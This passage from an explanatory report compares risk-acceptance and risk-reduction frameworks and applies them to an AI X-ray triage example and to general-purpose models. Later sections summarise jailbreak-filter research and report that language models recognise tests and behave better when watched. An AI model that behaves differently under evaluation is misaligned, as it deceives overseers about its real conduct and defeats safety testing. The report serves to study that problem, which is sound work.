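Whether a risk falls within HSE's limits also depends on how the company defines the group at risk. Suppose one of the five serious harms is a death and each patient has one scan a year. Averaged over all patients, the annual risk of death is 1 in 100,000, which is in the tolerable region. But only the 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung are in danger, and their risk is 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit for the public. HSE did not write its limits for hospital patients, so the comparison is only an illustration, but it shows that an average can hide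 a serious risk to a small group.

HSE found the same problem with domestic gas. In the late 1990s, the average risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, low enough to be broadly acceptable. HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords skipped safety checks and put their tenants at much greater risk.

HSE acknowledges that its upper limits on risk "rarely bite", since most industries do much better. In 1999/2000, even construction workers had a risk of death of about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. In practice, most of the pressure to reduce risk comes from ALARP, which also applies below the limit. The British approach began with nuclear power, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains in one document that other industries need not use exactly the same limits. Some engineers are more critical, including Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues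 in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

### Aviation's one in a billion

Aviation uses a stricter limit. For large passenger aircraft, European and US regulators expect any failure condition that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is.

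Regulators derived the figure from accident records. In the past, serious accidents occurred about once in a million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them involved aircraft systems. Regulators therefore aimed for no more than one catastrophe from system failures in ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided this limit among them, which gives one in a billion hours for each.

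The limit leads manufacturers to use independent backups, because they cannot show by test flights alone that a part fails less than once in a billion hours. If two separate controllers each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion, as long as nothing can disable both at once.

Aviation has the best-known numerical limit on the probability of failure, but aircraft manufacturers do not apply it directly to software errors or have to calculate a probability for them. Instead, they follow development procedures that become more demanding as the possible consequences get worse. If two controllers run the same faulty program, both may fail at the same moment, so multiplying their separate failure probabilities no longer gives the probability that both fail.

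### Who sets the level for AI

AI risk frameworks generally let each organisation decide how much risk to accept. The OECD recommends thresholds that separate low, medium and high severity and likelihood, but companies choose where to set them. NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance either, but says that development and deployment should stop safely when an AI system presents unacceptable risks, for example when severe harm is occurring. The EU AI Act requires providers to judge the residual risk acceptable but gives no figure, which leaves much of the detail to the draft European standard.

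ISO 14971, which AAMI (2019) adopted word for word in the United States, also lets the manufacturer decide how much risk is acceptable. It requires objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Unlike under the AI frameworks, the manufacturer must set its criteria in advance and a regulator may check them. When the FDA reviews a risk management plan, it looks mainly at these criteria and at the method for judging the overall residual risk.

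Suppose the X-ray company's plan accepts no more than 2 serious harms in 100,000 scans, and the estimate is 5. The FDA would see both figures. A company using NIST's framework could also set that limit in advance, but an outside reviewer might not see it. An AI framework could adopt the medical device practice of having an outside reviewer see both the limit and the estimate, without setting the same limit for every company.

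### Whether numerical limits suit AI

The main argument for numerical limits is that they make decisions about risk more rigorous. A company that sets a limit of "5 in 100,000" must explain how it chose that figure, and other people can challenge it. If the limit is just "low", one manager may take it to mean one death in a thousand and another one in a million, without either realizing they disagree. People can also use numbers to compare two versions of a product, or to notice that a company is spending heavily on a small risk while neglecting a larger one.

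Quantifying risk matters even more when a product has many users. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million as broadly acceptable for an individual. If a chatbot exposed each of a billion users to that risk, it would kill about 1,000 people a year. A limit for AI would therefore need to cover the total harm as well as the risk to each person.

The argument against setting risk limits is that developers often lack the data to show they have met them, particularly for the most serious harms. If a disaster has never happened, there are no past cases from which to estimate its frequency. Chemical engineers can still assess an accident they expect less than once in 5,000 years by combining failure rates for valves, pumps and alarms, which they know from long experience. AI developers have no comparable records for the steps that might lead to a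 catastrophe.

Attackers make the probability of failure even harder to estimate. If someone finds a way round a model's safeguards and shares it online, that probability can jump overnight even though the model has not changed. An estimate based on last month's attacks may therefore be too low. Attackers could also use published safety figures to choose which model to try first.

Companies may also treat a guess as a measurement. If experts put the chance of a disaster anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 a year, a developer could choose a figure below the limit. A regulator could reduce this temptation by requiring developers to report the whole range and applying the limit to the upper end. For a very uncertain risk, that might stop nearly every product, including some that would save lives.

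These objections apply much less to the X-ray software. Hospitals can count missed collapsed lungs and follow what happens to the patients, so the company can check its estimate each year. A numerical limit is reasonable, as long as the company also compares the harm with what happens without the software. If 20 patients a year suffered serious harm when radiologists read the images in order of arrival, software that reduced this to 5 would be an improvement, even though 5 exceeds the company's limit of 2.

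Developers cannot currently demonstrate that a general-purpose model meets a fixed limit on the probability of catastrophe from deliberate misuse. Many instead set capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do rather than on how likely a catastrophe is. They could still publish estimates with ranges and set numerical limits for events they can count, such as how often a safeguard fails in a realistic test. If the estimate for one step in the chain of events leading to harm were far more uncertain than the others, the developer would know to study that step next.

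## Reducing risk

The X-ray company has decided to accept no more than 2 serious harms in 100,000 scans, but it estimates 5. Its engineers propose two ways to reduce the risk. They could retrain the model on more images of collapsed lungs, which would cut the share it misses from 5% to 3%. The company could also have radiologists read every scan within an hour, which would cut a missed patient's chance of serious harm from 10% to 2%.

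### Why design comes first

Under Guide 51, a manufacturer tries inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. All three could address one hazard in the X-ray software, that a junior doctor takes "routine" to mean "normal" and sends a patient home:

- **Design:** the company removes the word "routine" from the screen and simply shows the images in order.
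- **Guard:** the hospital's computer system blocks the discharge until a radiologist has signed a report.
- **Information:** the manual explains that "routine" does not mean "normal".

The design change works even if the doctor is tired and has never opened the manual. The guard works only if the computer system is running and nobody has found a way to override it. The manual helps only if the doctor has read it and remembers it under pressure. Each later measure relies more on equipment and people behaving as planned. Adding more warnings doesn't solve this because, according to ISO/IEC, unnecessary information makes the essential warnings less valuable.

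Chemical engineers reached the same view from experience. Ellis notes in *Making Facilities Safer by Design* that accidents in process plants normally involve the failure of several protective barriers. He quotes the motto of Trevor Kletz, who introduced inherent safety to the industry in the 1970s: "What you don't have, can't leak."

ISO 14971 (ISO, 2019) sets the same order for medical devices, and Article 9 of the EU AI Act also adopts it. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer should first seek a safe design, then use barriers and alarms where a safe design is not practicable. Written warnings and user training come last.

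The order reflects how dependable each kind of measure is, not how much it reduces the risk. In the X-ray example, the one-hour rule has the larger effect:

| Measures | Missed patients a year | Chance of serious harm | Serious harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| Retraining only | 30 | 10% | 3 |
| One-hour rule only | 50 | 2% | 1 |
| Both | 30 | 2% | 0.6 |

On these figures, the company could adopt the rule, skip the retraining and still meet its limit of 2. But the 2% assumes that hospitals always follow the rule. If they followed it for only half of the missed patients, the average chance of harm would be 6%, and the company could expect 3 serious harms a year without retraining and 1.8 with it. Retraining keeps the risk within the limit even if hospitals break the rule for half of these patients, and they are most likely to break it on their busiest nights.

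The rule's place in the order of risk reduction measures depends on how the company implements it. If the rule is only a sentence in the manual, it is information for users. If the software moves an image to the top of the list after 45 minutes and alerts a second radiologist, it is a protective device. Under Guide 51, information cannot replace a protective device, so the company should build the alert if it reasonably can.

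### Accepting and transferring risk

Organisations that follow ISO 31000 or NIST's framework have more options, and some of them leave the victim's risk unchanged.

| Document | Responses | Order of priority | Can the organisation pass the risk on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide 51 and ISO 14971 | Safe design, guards, information | Fixed | No |
| ISO 31000 | Avoid, take or increase, remove the source, change the likelihood or consequences, share, retain | None | Yes, through contracts or insurance |
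| NIST framework | Mitigate, transfer, avoid, accept | None | Yes |
| OECD guidance | Cease, prevent, mitigate | Depends on the firm's part in the harm | No |

ISO 31000 (ISO, 2018) calls for a treatment plan that shows the order in which the organisation will carry out its measures. The order is about timing, so a company could schedule a warning label first and a redesign last.

Suppose the X-ray company pays €1 million in compensation for each serious harm. It expects to pay €5 million a year, though a bad year could cost far more. An insurer offers to cover all of a year's compensation for €6 million. Buying the policy counts as risk treatment under ISO 31000, but the software still misses 50 patients a year and five people still suffer serious harm. A NIST workshop presentation nevertheless lists insurance and warranties under "prevention measures", next to data management and model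 editing.

Insurance can protect patients indirectly. An insurer might refuse cover until the company builds the 45-minute alert, or charge less once it has retrained the model. The policy also helps ensure there is money to compensate patients who are harmed. But a company that no longer pays for each injury has less reason to prevent injuries.

Accepting a risk is closer to normal practice in product safety, since every manufacturer accepts some residual risk, but the standards differ on what may justify it. ISO 14971 lets a manufacturer, as a last resort, use a device's medical benefit to justify a risk that exceeds the company's own criteria, but it doesn't let the manufacturer count business advantages. ISO 31000 allows economic reasons alongside others and sets no limit on the risk an organisation may keep.

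NIST's *Manage*, the part of its guidance on responding to risks, says that a risk the developer accepts or transfers may affect the organisations and people who buy or use the system. It suggests recording such risks and telling those buyers and users about them. The hospital would then know about the missed collapsed lungs, although the patient might not. NIST also asks organisations to consider workable alternatives that do not use AI. This resembles inherently safe design, because a hospital that hires another night radiologist instead of buying the software has no misranked images.

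### How the OECD divides responsibility

Under the OECD guidance, a company that causes harm must stop or prevent it. A company that contributes substantially to harm that others also cause must end its own contribution and use its influence to reduce the remaining harm. A company connected to the harm only through a business relationship should press the other business to act.

In one of the OECD's scenarios, a company develops AI to detect skin cancer and buys labelled images from a supplier. The supplier's workers review thousands of images, some of them graphic. Many of the workers report damage to their mental health, but the supplier offers them no support. The developer is linked to this harm but has neither caused nor contributed to it. It could make support for the workers a condition of the contract, or offer the supplier further orders if conditions improve. If it keeps buying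 and does nothing, it may over time come to contribute to the harm.

The OECD treats ending a business relationship as a last resort, partly because some suppliers are hard to replace. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips or general-purpose models. A seller also keeps some influence after the sale, since it can withhold updates or stop running the servers that a customer's system needs.

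These rules would help the X-ray company deal with a hospital that ignores the one-hour limit, and Guide 51 has no equivalent. The rules conflict with NIST's options, which include transferring and accepting risk. The OECD holds that one enterprise's responsibility "should not be shifted to others", and its glossary limits "Treat" to ceasing, preventing or mitigating risk. Yet in the same entry the OECD describes NIST's actions as "generally consistent" with its own recommendations, and mentions transfer and acceptance without comment. A company that relied on that entry could believe that buying insurance was enough to meet both the OECD's recommendations and NIST's.

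### Sorting AI safeguards

For generative AI, the OECD lists measures such as content filters, caps on the number of outputs, licences and staff training. It presents them as examples to consider and does not rank them. Guide 51's order can supply a ranking, though some safeguards fit it awkwardly:

| Safeguard | Category | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a function, such as the ability to send emails | Design | Nobody adding the function later |
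| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Design | The model not getting the material elsewhere |
| Safety training | Disputed | Learned behaviour holding up in unfamiliar situations |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Guard | The filter recognising harmful content and staying switched on |
| Identity checks and limits on use | Guard | Correct information about users |
| Shut-off switch | Guard, like a machine's emergency stop | Someone noticing the problem in time |
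| Human oversight | Guard, or information if only the manual asks for it | Attention, time and authority |
| Usage rules and warnings | Information | Users following them |

Experiments suggest that removing dangerous material from training data can be a durable design measure. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological threats before training several language models. The models performed as well as before on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of it. But they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool, so connecting such a model to the internet may undo much of the benefit.

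Filters have improved quickly. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested filters for Anthropic's Claude on 10,000 artificial attempts to obtain forbidden answers. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% with them. The filters increased the computing required by about 24%. In a public challenge that followed, four of 339 participants got past them at all eight levels. Anthropic's next version, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, required far less computing and refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Testers spent 1,700 hours on it without finding a single method that worked on all the forbidden questions.

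The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found ways to bypass the safeguards of every system it had examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). It also found that safeguards were getting harder to bypass. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later.

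These results fit Guide 51's view that guards can work well and still fail or be defeated by someone determined. A developer can reasonably rely on a good filter to stop casual misuse, but should not treat 4.4% as a fixed failure rate, because attackers choose the attempts most likely to succeed and can repeat them. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, users can also run it without the filters, but any gaps in its training data still affect the downloaded model.

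### Whether safety training counts as safe design

Safety training teaches a model to behave acceptably, for example by rewarding it for refusing harmful requests. On paper, it seems to count as design, because Guide 51's definition covers changes to a product's "operating characteristics" and safety training changes the model itself rather than adding a separate part that a user could switch off.

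Safety training usually leaves the dangerous ability in place, which is a reason to class it as a protective device. A shredder trained to recognise fingers and stop its motor still has sharp cutters, so the owner's safety depends on it recognising every finger, including one in a glove. An engineer would treat the recognition system as a protective device even if the maker had built it into the motor. The results for Claude without filters also support this classification, since the model already had safety training and 86% of the artificial jailbreak attempts still succeeded.

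ISO/IEC put design first because built-in measures are likely to remain effective. It is better to classify a measure by how likely it is to remain effective than by where it is in the system. Safety training fails against deliberate misuse in much the same way as a guard does, so the developer should count it as a guard and look for a design measure as well. The case for counting it as a guard is weaker when the harm is accidental. If training makes a chatbot less likely to invent a medicine dose, ordinary customers have no reason to work against that training, and the improvement should last as long as they keep asking similar questions.

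Retraining the X-ray model is a design measure in this weaker sense. It makes the hazard less frequent but does not eliminate it, and the patients are not trying to defeat the retraining.

### Human oversight and over-reliance

In many AI safeguards, the last step is a person who can overrule the system. A supplement to Guide 51 covers protective measures that people and machines share, mainly guards and complementary measures, according to BSI. The supplement excludes medical devices, but its classification also fits an AI safeguard in which a radiologist reads every X-ray.

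ISO's final draft guidance on machine learning, *Medical devices* (2026), calls human oversight critical for devices that can choose and carry out a treatment with little user involvement. It also warns that even well-trained clinicians may struggle to understand how such devices reach their conclusions. A hospital may therefore rely on doctors to catch errors they have no good way of detecting.

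In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, and deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level gave the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

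This experiment had an unusually high error rate, so the figures may not carry over to a hospital. But Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) found an effect in the same direction when they pooled studies of decision support in healthcare for their review *Automation bias*. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

Long use of AI may also weaken the skills people need to oversee it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the drop.

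More accurate software can make the overseer's job harder, because it is difficult to stay alert for rare errors. Suppose the X-ray software marks 90,000 images a year as routine. Before retraining, about 1 in 1,800 of them shows a collapsed lung, and afterwards 1 in 3,000. A radiologist could work for weeks without seeing one. Airports have a similar problem with baggage screeners, and keep them alert by adding fake weapons to the X-ray images of real bags. Hospitals could similarly mix X-rays of known collapsed lungs into the routine list, which would also show how many the radiologists miss.

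The X-ray company could also guard against over-reliance by having radiologists record their own finding before they see how the software ranked the image. This kind of control is more dependable than a reminder to stay critical, because radiologists cannot skip it.

### New risks from the two measures

ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to check whether a measure against one risk has created or increased another, and ISO 31000 contains a similar warning.

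Retraining could make the software mark too many images as urgent, which would lengthen the urgent list and make the patients on it wait longer. After retraining, the software correctly flags 970 of the 1,000 collapsed lungs. If the longer wait seriously harmed 1 in 500 of those patients, it would add about two serious harms a year and cancel the gain from retraining. The new model might also do worse on images from one type of scanner while doing better on average. NSF explains that, under ISO's machine-learning specification, manufacturers should define in advance what will trigger retraining and when they will go back to an earlier version.

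The one-hour rule puts pressure on the staff. At 100,000 scans a year, radiologists receive about 274 a day, and one person may have to read all those that arrive at night. That person may interrupt an urgent case to read a routine one within the hour. People are also more likely to over-rely on software when they feel they have no time to check it, according to Greenlight Guru, a company that sells quality software to device makers, in its summary of earlier machine-learning guidance.

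The estimate of 0.6 serious harms a year assumes that a radiologist who opens the image will see the collapsed lung. Suppose hurried radiologists overlook it in 3 of the 30 images that the retrained software has wrongly marked as routine, and half of those patients come to serious harm because the hospital sends them home. That adds 1.5 harms to the 0.54 expected among the other 27 patients, for a total of 2.04, which is more than three times the original estimate and just over the company's limit. The company needs to find out how often radiologists miss a collapsed lung in images marked as routine before it relies on the rule.

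## Verifying and validating the result

The X-ray company has chosen its measures: a retrained model, a rule that radiologists read every scan within an hour, and an alert to a second radiologist after 45 minutes. These should bring the risk below the company's limit of 2 serious harms in 100,000 scans, but the company still needs evidence that they work. Engineers get this evidence through verification, which confirms that a product meets its specified requirements, and validation, which confirms that it serves its intended use safely in practice.

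The company might require the model to mark at least 97% of collapsed lungs as urgent, the alert to go out after 45 minutes, and every ranking to stay attached to the right patient. Testers can verify these requirements without visiting a hospital. They run X-rays with known diagnoses through the software, leave some images unread on a test system, and time the alert.

To validate the product, the company has to find out whether patients with collapsed lungs get treatment in time once a hospital uses it. Treatment may still come too late even if the software meets every requirement. Suppose the alert appears on the second radiologist's office computer, as specified, but that radiologist is at home at night. The fault is in the requirement, so checking the software against it would never reveal the problem. Conversely, an alert that goes out after 47 minutes fails verification, although the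 delay may not harm anyone.

Machine-learning developers use "validation" in another sense. They hold back some of their data during training and use it to check whether the model is still improving or whether they can stop. A developer who reports that a model "passed validation" may therefore mean only that its training is complete. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) warns about the difference between the two senses. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted the report as a national standard.

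### Where the frameworks place these checks

Guide 51 has a validation step but no separate verification step. Some of the test methods intended for this step would count as verification elsewhere, such as pushing a finger-sized probe into a shredder's slot to check a stated dimension. ISO 14971 explicitly requires a manufacturer to verify that it has put each risk control measure in place and that the measure is effective. The X-ray company would therefore need one record showing that the alert exists and another showing that it shortens the wait.

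NIST groups both activities under "test, evaluation, verification and validation", most of which belongs to its Measure function. NIST says organisations should show that a system is valid and reliable, measure its performance in conditions similar to real use, and record how far the results apply beyond the test conditions. They should also show that the residual risk is within their risk tolerance. This step is similar to the final comparison in Guide 51. Finally, they should evaluate whether their testing methods were effective, much as Guide 51 calls for validation of the risk assessment procedure.

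The OECD treats validation as part of a lifecycle phase rather than a distinct step, and none of its four steps ends with evidence that a treatment worked. Monitoring and review, part of Govern, comes closest, but much of it happens after release. The X-ray company could therefore follow all four steps and still release an alert that nobody had tried on a night shift. The EU AI Act is stricter because it requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds they set beforehand. The draft European standard also has its own clause on testing.

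### Safety integrity levels

None of these documents states how much evidence is enough. Functional safety engineers have worked on that question for decades, and their main standard is IEC 61508. It covers safety functions, which bring equipment to a safe state or keep it there. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each corresponding to a range of failure rates.

For functions that act only occasionally, the measure is the average probability of failing when needed. For functions in frequent or continuous use, it is the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The table combines figures from The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) and Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*.

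| Level | Probability of failing when needed | Reduction in risk | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 times | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 times | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

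Suppose a chemical reactor overheats about once in five years, and its operator will tolerate one explosion in 10,000 years. The automatic shutdown may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times the reactor overheats, which puts it in SIL 3. At the strictest end of the scale, HSE does not accept a claim of fewer than one dangerous failure in a billion hours for any system.

An X-ray model that misses 3% of collapsed lungs would be in the range for SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. This is only a rough comparison, because medical devices have their own standards.

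A model within the right range would not qualify for the level on that basis alone. The slides in IEC (2022) distinguish random hardware failures, whose rate engineers can calculate from component data, from systematic failures such as coding errors. For software errors, IEC 61508 relies mainly on prescribed methods, which become more demanding as the level rises. These include a written specification, a link from each requirement to the code and tests that cover it, and independent reviews.

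### Why learned models do not fit

The company can apply these methods to the 45-minute alert. A programmer starts from one sentence in the specification, writes a few lines of code for it and adds a test. An inspector can trace the sentence to its code and test, or work back from them to the sentence.

When a model learns to recognize a collapsed lung from thousands of images, the training data takes the place of a written specification, as ISO/IEC TR 5469 explains. An inspector who wants to know why the model ranked an image as routine therefore has no written rule to trace the decision back to.

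The company also cannot test each safety measure separately. Adding images of collapsed lungs without chest drains, to stop the model from relying on the drains, may also change how the model ranks blurred or rotated X-rays. In ordinary software, engineers usually design safety measures so that they do not interfere with one another.

Test coverage is also much less informative. Engineers often measure how much of a program their tests have run, since each branch of the code usually handles a different situation. But a typical image classifier puts every X-ray through the same calculations, so testing one image can run nearly all the code and reveal almost nothing about how the classifier will handle the next. Kapusta and colleagues add that a small change in the input can produce a very different output, and that usually no formal theory guarantees a model's behaviour.

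These problems do not affect every part of an AI system. ISO and IEC sort AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I:** existing functional safety standards are sufficient. The code libraries that run a neural network can belong here.
- **Class II:** existing standards are insufficient, but developers can close the gap with additional methods.
- **Class III:** developers have no known set of methods that would reduce the risk enough.

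Deep-learning models usually belong to Class II or III. TR 5469 describes two approaches for Class II. Developers can analyse a model until people understand its behaviour, and could then treat it as Class I. Or they can build confidence in the model from how they chose its data, trained it and tested it. ISO and IEC consider the first approach generally harder and devote most of their advice to the second.

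The AI's role also matters. It may make decisions within a safety function, help engineers develop one, influence it indirectly or have no effect on it. In the last case, even a Class III model is acceptable and may keep learning in use, because conventional safeguards keep people safe whatever it does. For example, a neural network can steer a factory robot if a separate controller stops the arm whenever someone enters its cage.

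The X-ray company's alert works on the same principle. It is a simple timer that applies to every unread image, so it still goes off when the model is wrong. This is much harder to do for a chatbot that gives medical advice, because a supervisor that detects a dangerous dose needs medical knowledge and may well be another learned model.

### Newer standards for AI and vehicles

TR 5469 contains information but no requirements, which a planned successor, TS 22440, is to supply. According to the proposal published by BSI, existing general functional safety standards do not comprehensively address AI, which makes AI difficult for industry to adopt. Part 1 of TS 22440 will contain the requirements, for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. Part 2 gives guidance and covers how security threats can affect safety, according to BSI's *New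 Work Item Proposal*. AI specialists and functional safety engineers are jointly writing the series.

The draft third edition of IEC 61508 published by BSI covers Class I software directly but Class II software only in combination with TS 22440.

Carmakers faced a related problem earlier. A car can fail to recognise a white lorry against a bright sky even when its camera, computer and brakes all work as designed. A standard about faults does not help here, because no part has broken. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such hazards, which come from an inadequate specification or from limits on what the system can do. It includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse.

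ISO 21448 suits the X-ray model better than IEC 61508 does, although it applies only to road vehicles. In most of the model's misses, the software runs correctly but gives the wrong answer. Under ISO 21448, developers address known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones. AI developers do little of this searching. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test for risks defined in advance, and only two test for entirely unforeseen behaviour.

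ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), combines the two approaches for AI in cars. It covers poor outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, and focuses on machine learning. It also describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

All of these documents except TR 5469 are in preparation or under revision. The software part of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* reached the final-draft stage in June 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition. The other dates in the table come from project pages for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* and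 ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*.

| Document | Subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Functional safety in general | Second edition (2010) in force, third edition expected in early 2027 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in functional safety | Published in January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | The same, with requirements | In preparation; comments on the draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026 |
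| ISO 21448 | Vehicle hazards that arise without a fault | Published in June 2022; work on a new draft began on 3 July 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in December 2024; ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026 |

### How much a test can prove

If nobody can inspect a model's rules, testing has to carry more of the weight. Simple probability limits how much it can carry.

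Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want to know how high p could be before such a clean result became implausible, and by convention they often draw the line at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

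p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A hundred trials without a failure therefore support a claim that the rate is below about 3%, and a thousand support a claim that it is below about 0.3%.

The X-ray company needs 99 X-rays of collapsed lungs with no misses to claim a miss rate below 3%, according to the exact formula. With one miss, it would need 157 such X-rays. Only 1% of patients have a collapsed lung, so finding 99 would take roughly 10,000 scans.

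The test is hard to pass, because a model whose true miss rate is 3% would get through 99 images without a miss only about one time in twenty. Even a model that misses 1% would fail nearly two times in three. The company expects its retrained model to miss 3%, so a larger test would probably support only a weaker claim. For example, if the model missed 30 of 1,000 collapsed lungs, the company could claim a miss rate below about 4%.

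Testing the final outcome directly would take longer still. To show that serious harm occurs in fewer than 2 of 100,000 scans, the company would need about 150,000 scans with no serious harm, or a year and a half of hospital use. Even if the true rate were 0.6 in 100,000, as the company hopes, it would probably see at least one case of serious harm in that time. The company would do better to measure the miss rate, the alert and the radiologists' performance separately and then combine the results. That works only if it accounts for shared causes of failure, such as a crowded night when the alert goes unanswered and tired radiologists overlook more.

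Testing alone is not a practical way to demonstrate the failure rates that aviation requires. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 342,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 342 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) is the classic statement of this problem. It also rejects an obvious alternative, having separate teams write several versions of a program and multiplying the failure probabilities. Different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and showing that the versions fail independently would take as much testing as the original claim.

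Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Injuries are much more common, so the equivalent test would need only 3.9 million miles, which the same fleet could drive in about two months. Testing can therefore answer questions about frequent harms fairly quickly, but it leaves questions about the rare and worst harms open.

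### When the assumptions fail

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that the system stays the same. AI systems often break all three conditions.

Trials are not independent if they share a cause of failure. If the company's 99 X-rays came from 33 patients with three images each, and the model either recognised all of a patient's images or none, the test would in effect contain 33 trials. The upper bound would be about 9% instead of 3%. Yu and colleagues found that AI safety benchmarks typically report a single rate with no confidence interval, so readers can't tell from the score how strong a claim the test supports.

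The conditions of use can change after testing. A hospital may buy a new scanner, which changes the inputs, or it may decide that a condition it used to treat as routine is now urgent, so the same image requires a different answer. TR 5469 covers both kinds of change, the second of which is called concept drift. Neither shows up in the original test results, which is one reason to monitor the system after release.

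Updates raise a similar problem. After an ordinary software change, engineers can often identify the affected functions and retest those. Retraining may alter a model's response to any image, so strictly speaking the company has to start counting again from zero. A developer that updates its model every month can never accumulate the evidence a long test would give. Kapusta and colleagues therefore require continued work to maintain an approval, with new validation at set intervals or after certain events.

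Statistical test results are least reliable against attackers, who choose their inputs and can keep trying. We would learn very little about an attacker's chance of success from a million error-free trials on ordinary X-rays. In experiments that ISO and IEC describe, attackers made image classifiers give wrong answers by changing images too slightly for people to see and by putting stickers on real objects. Inputs that cause errors in one model often cause errors in others, so an attacker can practise on a different system. Red-teaming is a more relevant test for these attacks, but its results can't be converted into a failure rate.

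### Models that recognise tests

A general-purpose model can also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to do something similar, detecting official emissions tests and running more cleanly during them. Language models can do this without being programmed to, because their training data includes descriptions of AI tests and many test scenarios look artificial.

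In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

The problem had grown by early 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February by a large group of independent experts, concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. That month Anthropic also published its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes its tests of the model. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, had found no serious misbehaviour in a short examination. But because the model so often remarked that it was being tested, Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's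 alignment without substantial further experiments.

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, although recognition alone does not prove that it would act worse elsewhere. Some evidence for this effect comes from 2025, when Anthropic suppressed internal activity associated with artificial scenarios in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the model then misbehaved more often in some tests. The suppression may have had other effects, so the size of the change is hard to interpret.

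Suppose a chatbot completes 1,000 trials without a failure but recognises 900 of them as tests and behaves perfectly in those regardless of what it would do for a customer. Only the other 100 trials are informative, so the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 3%. If the chatbot recognised every trial, the test would give no upper bound. The testers cannot discard the recognised trials because they do not know which ones they are.

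More trials of the same kind do not help if a model can recognise that it is being tested. Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations, or can examine the model's internal activity as well as its answers. A classifier such as the X-ray model is much easier to test in this respect because it cannot recognise a test, although it can still do better on tidy archive images than on images from a busy ward.

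### Safety cases

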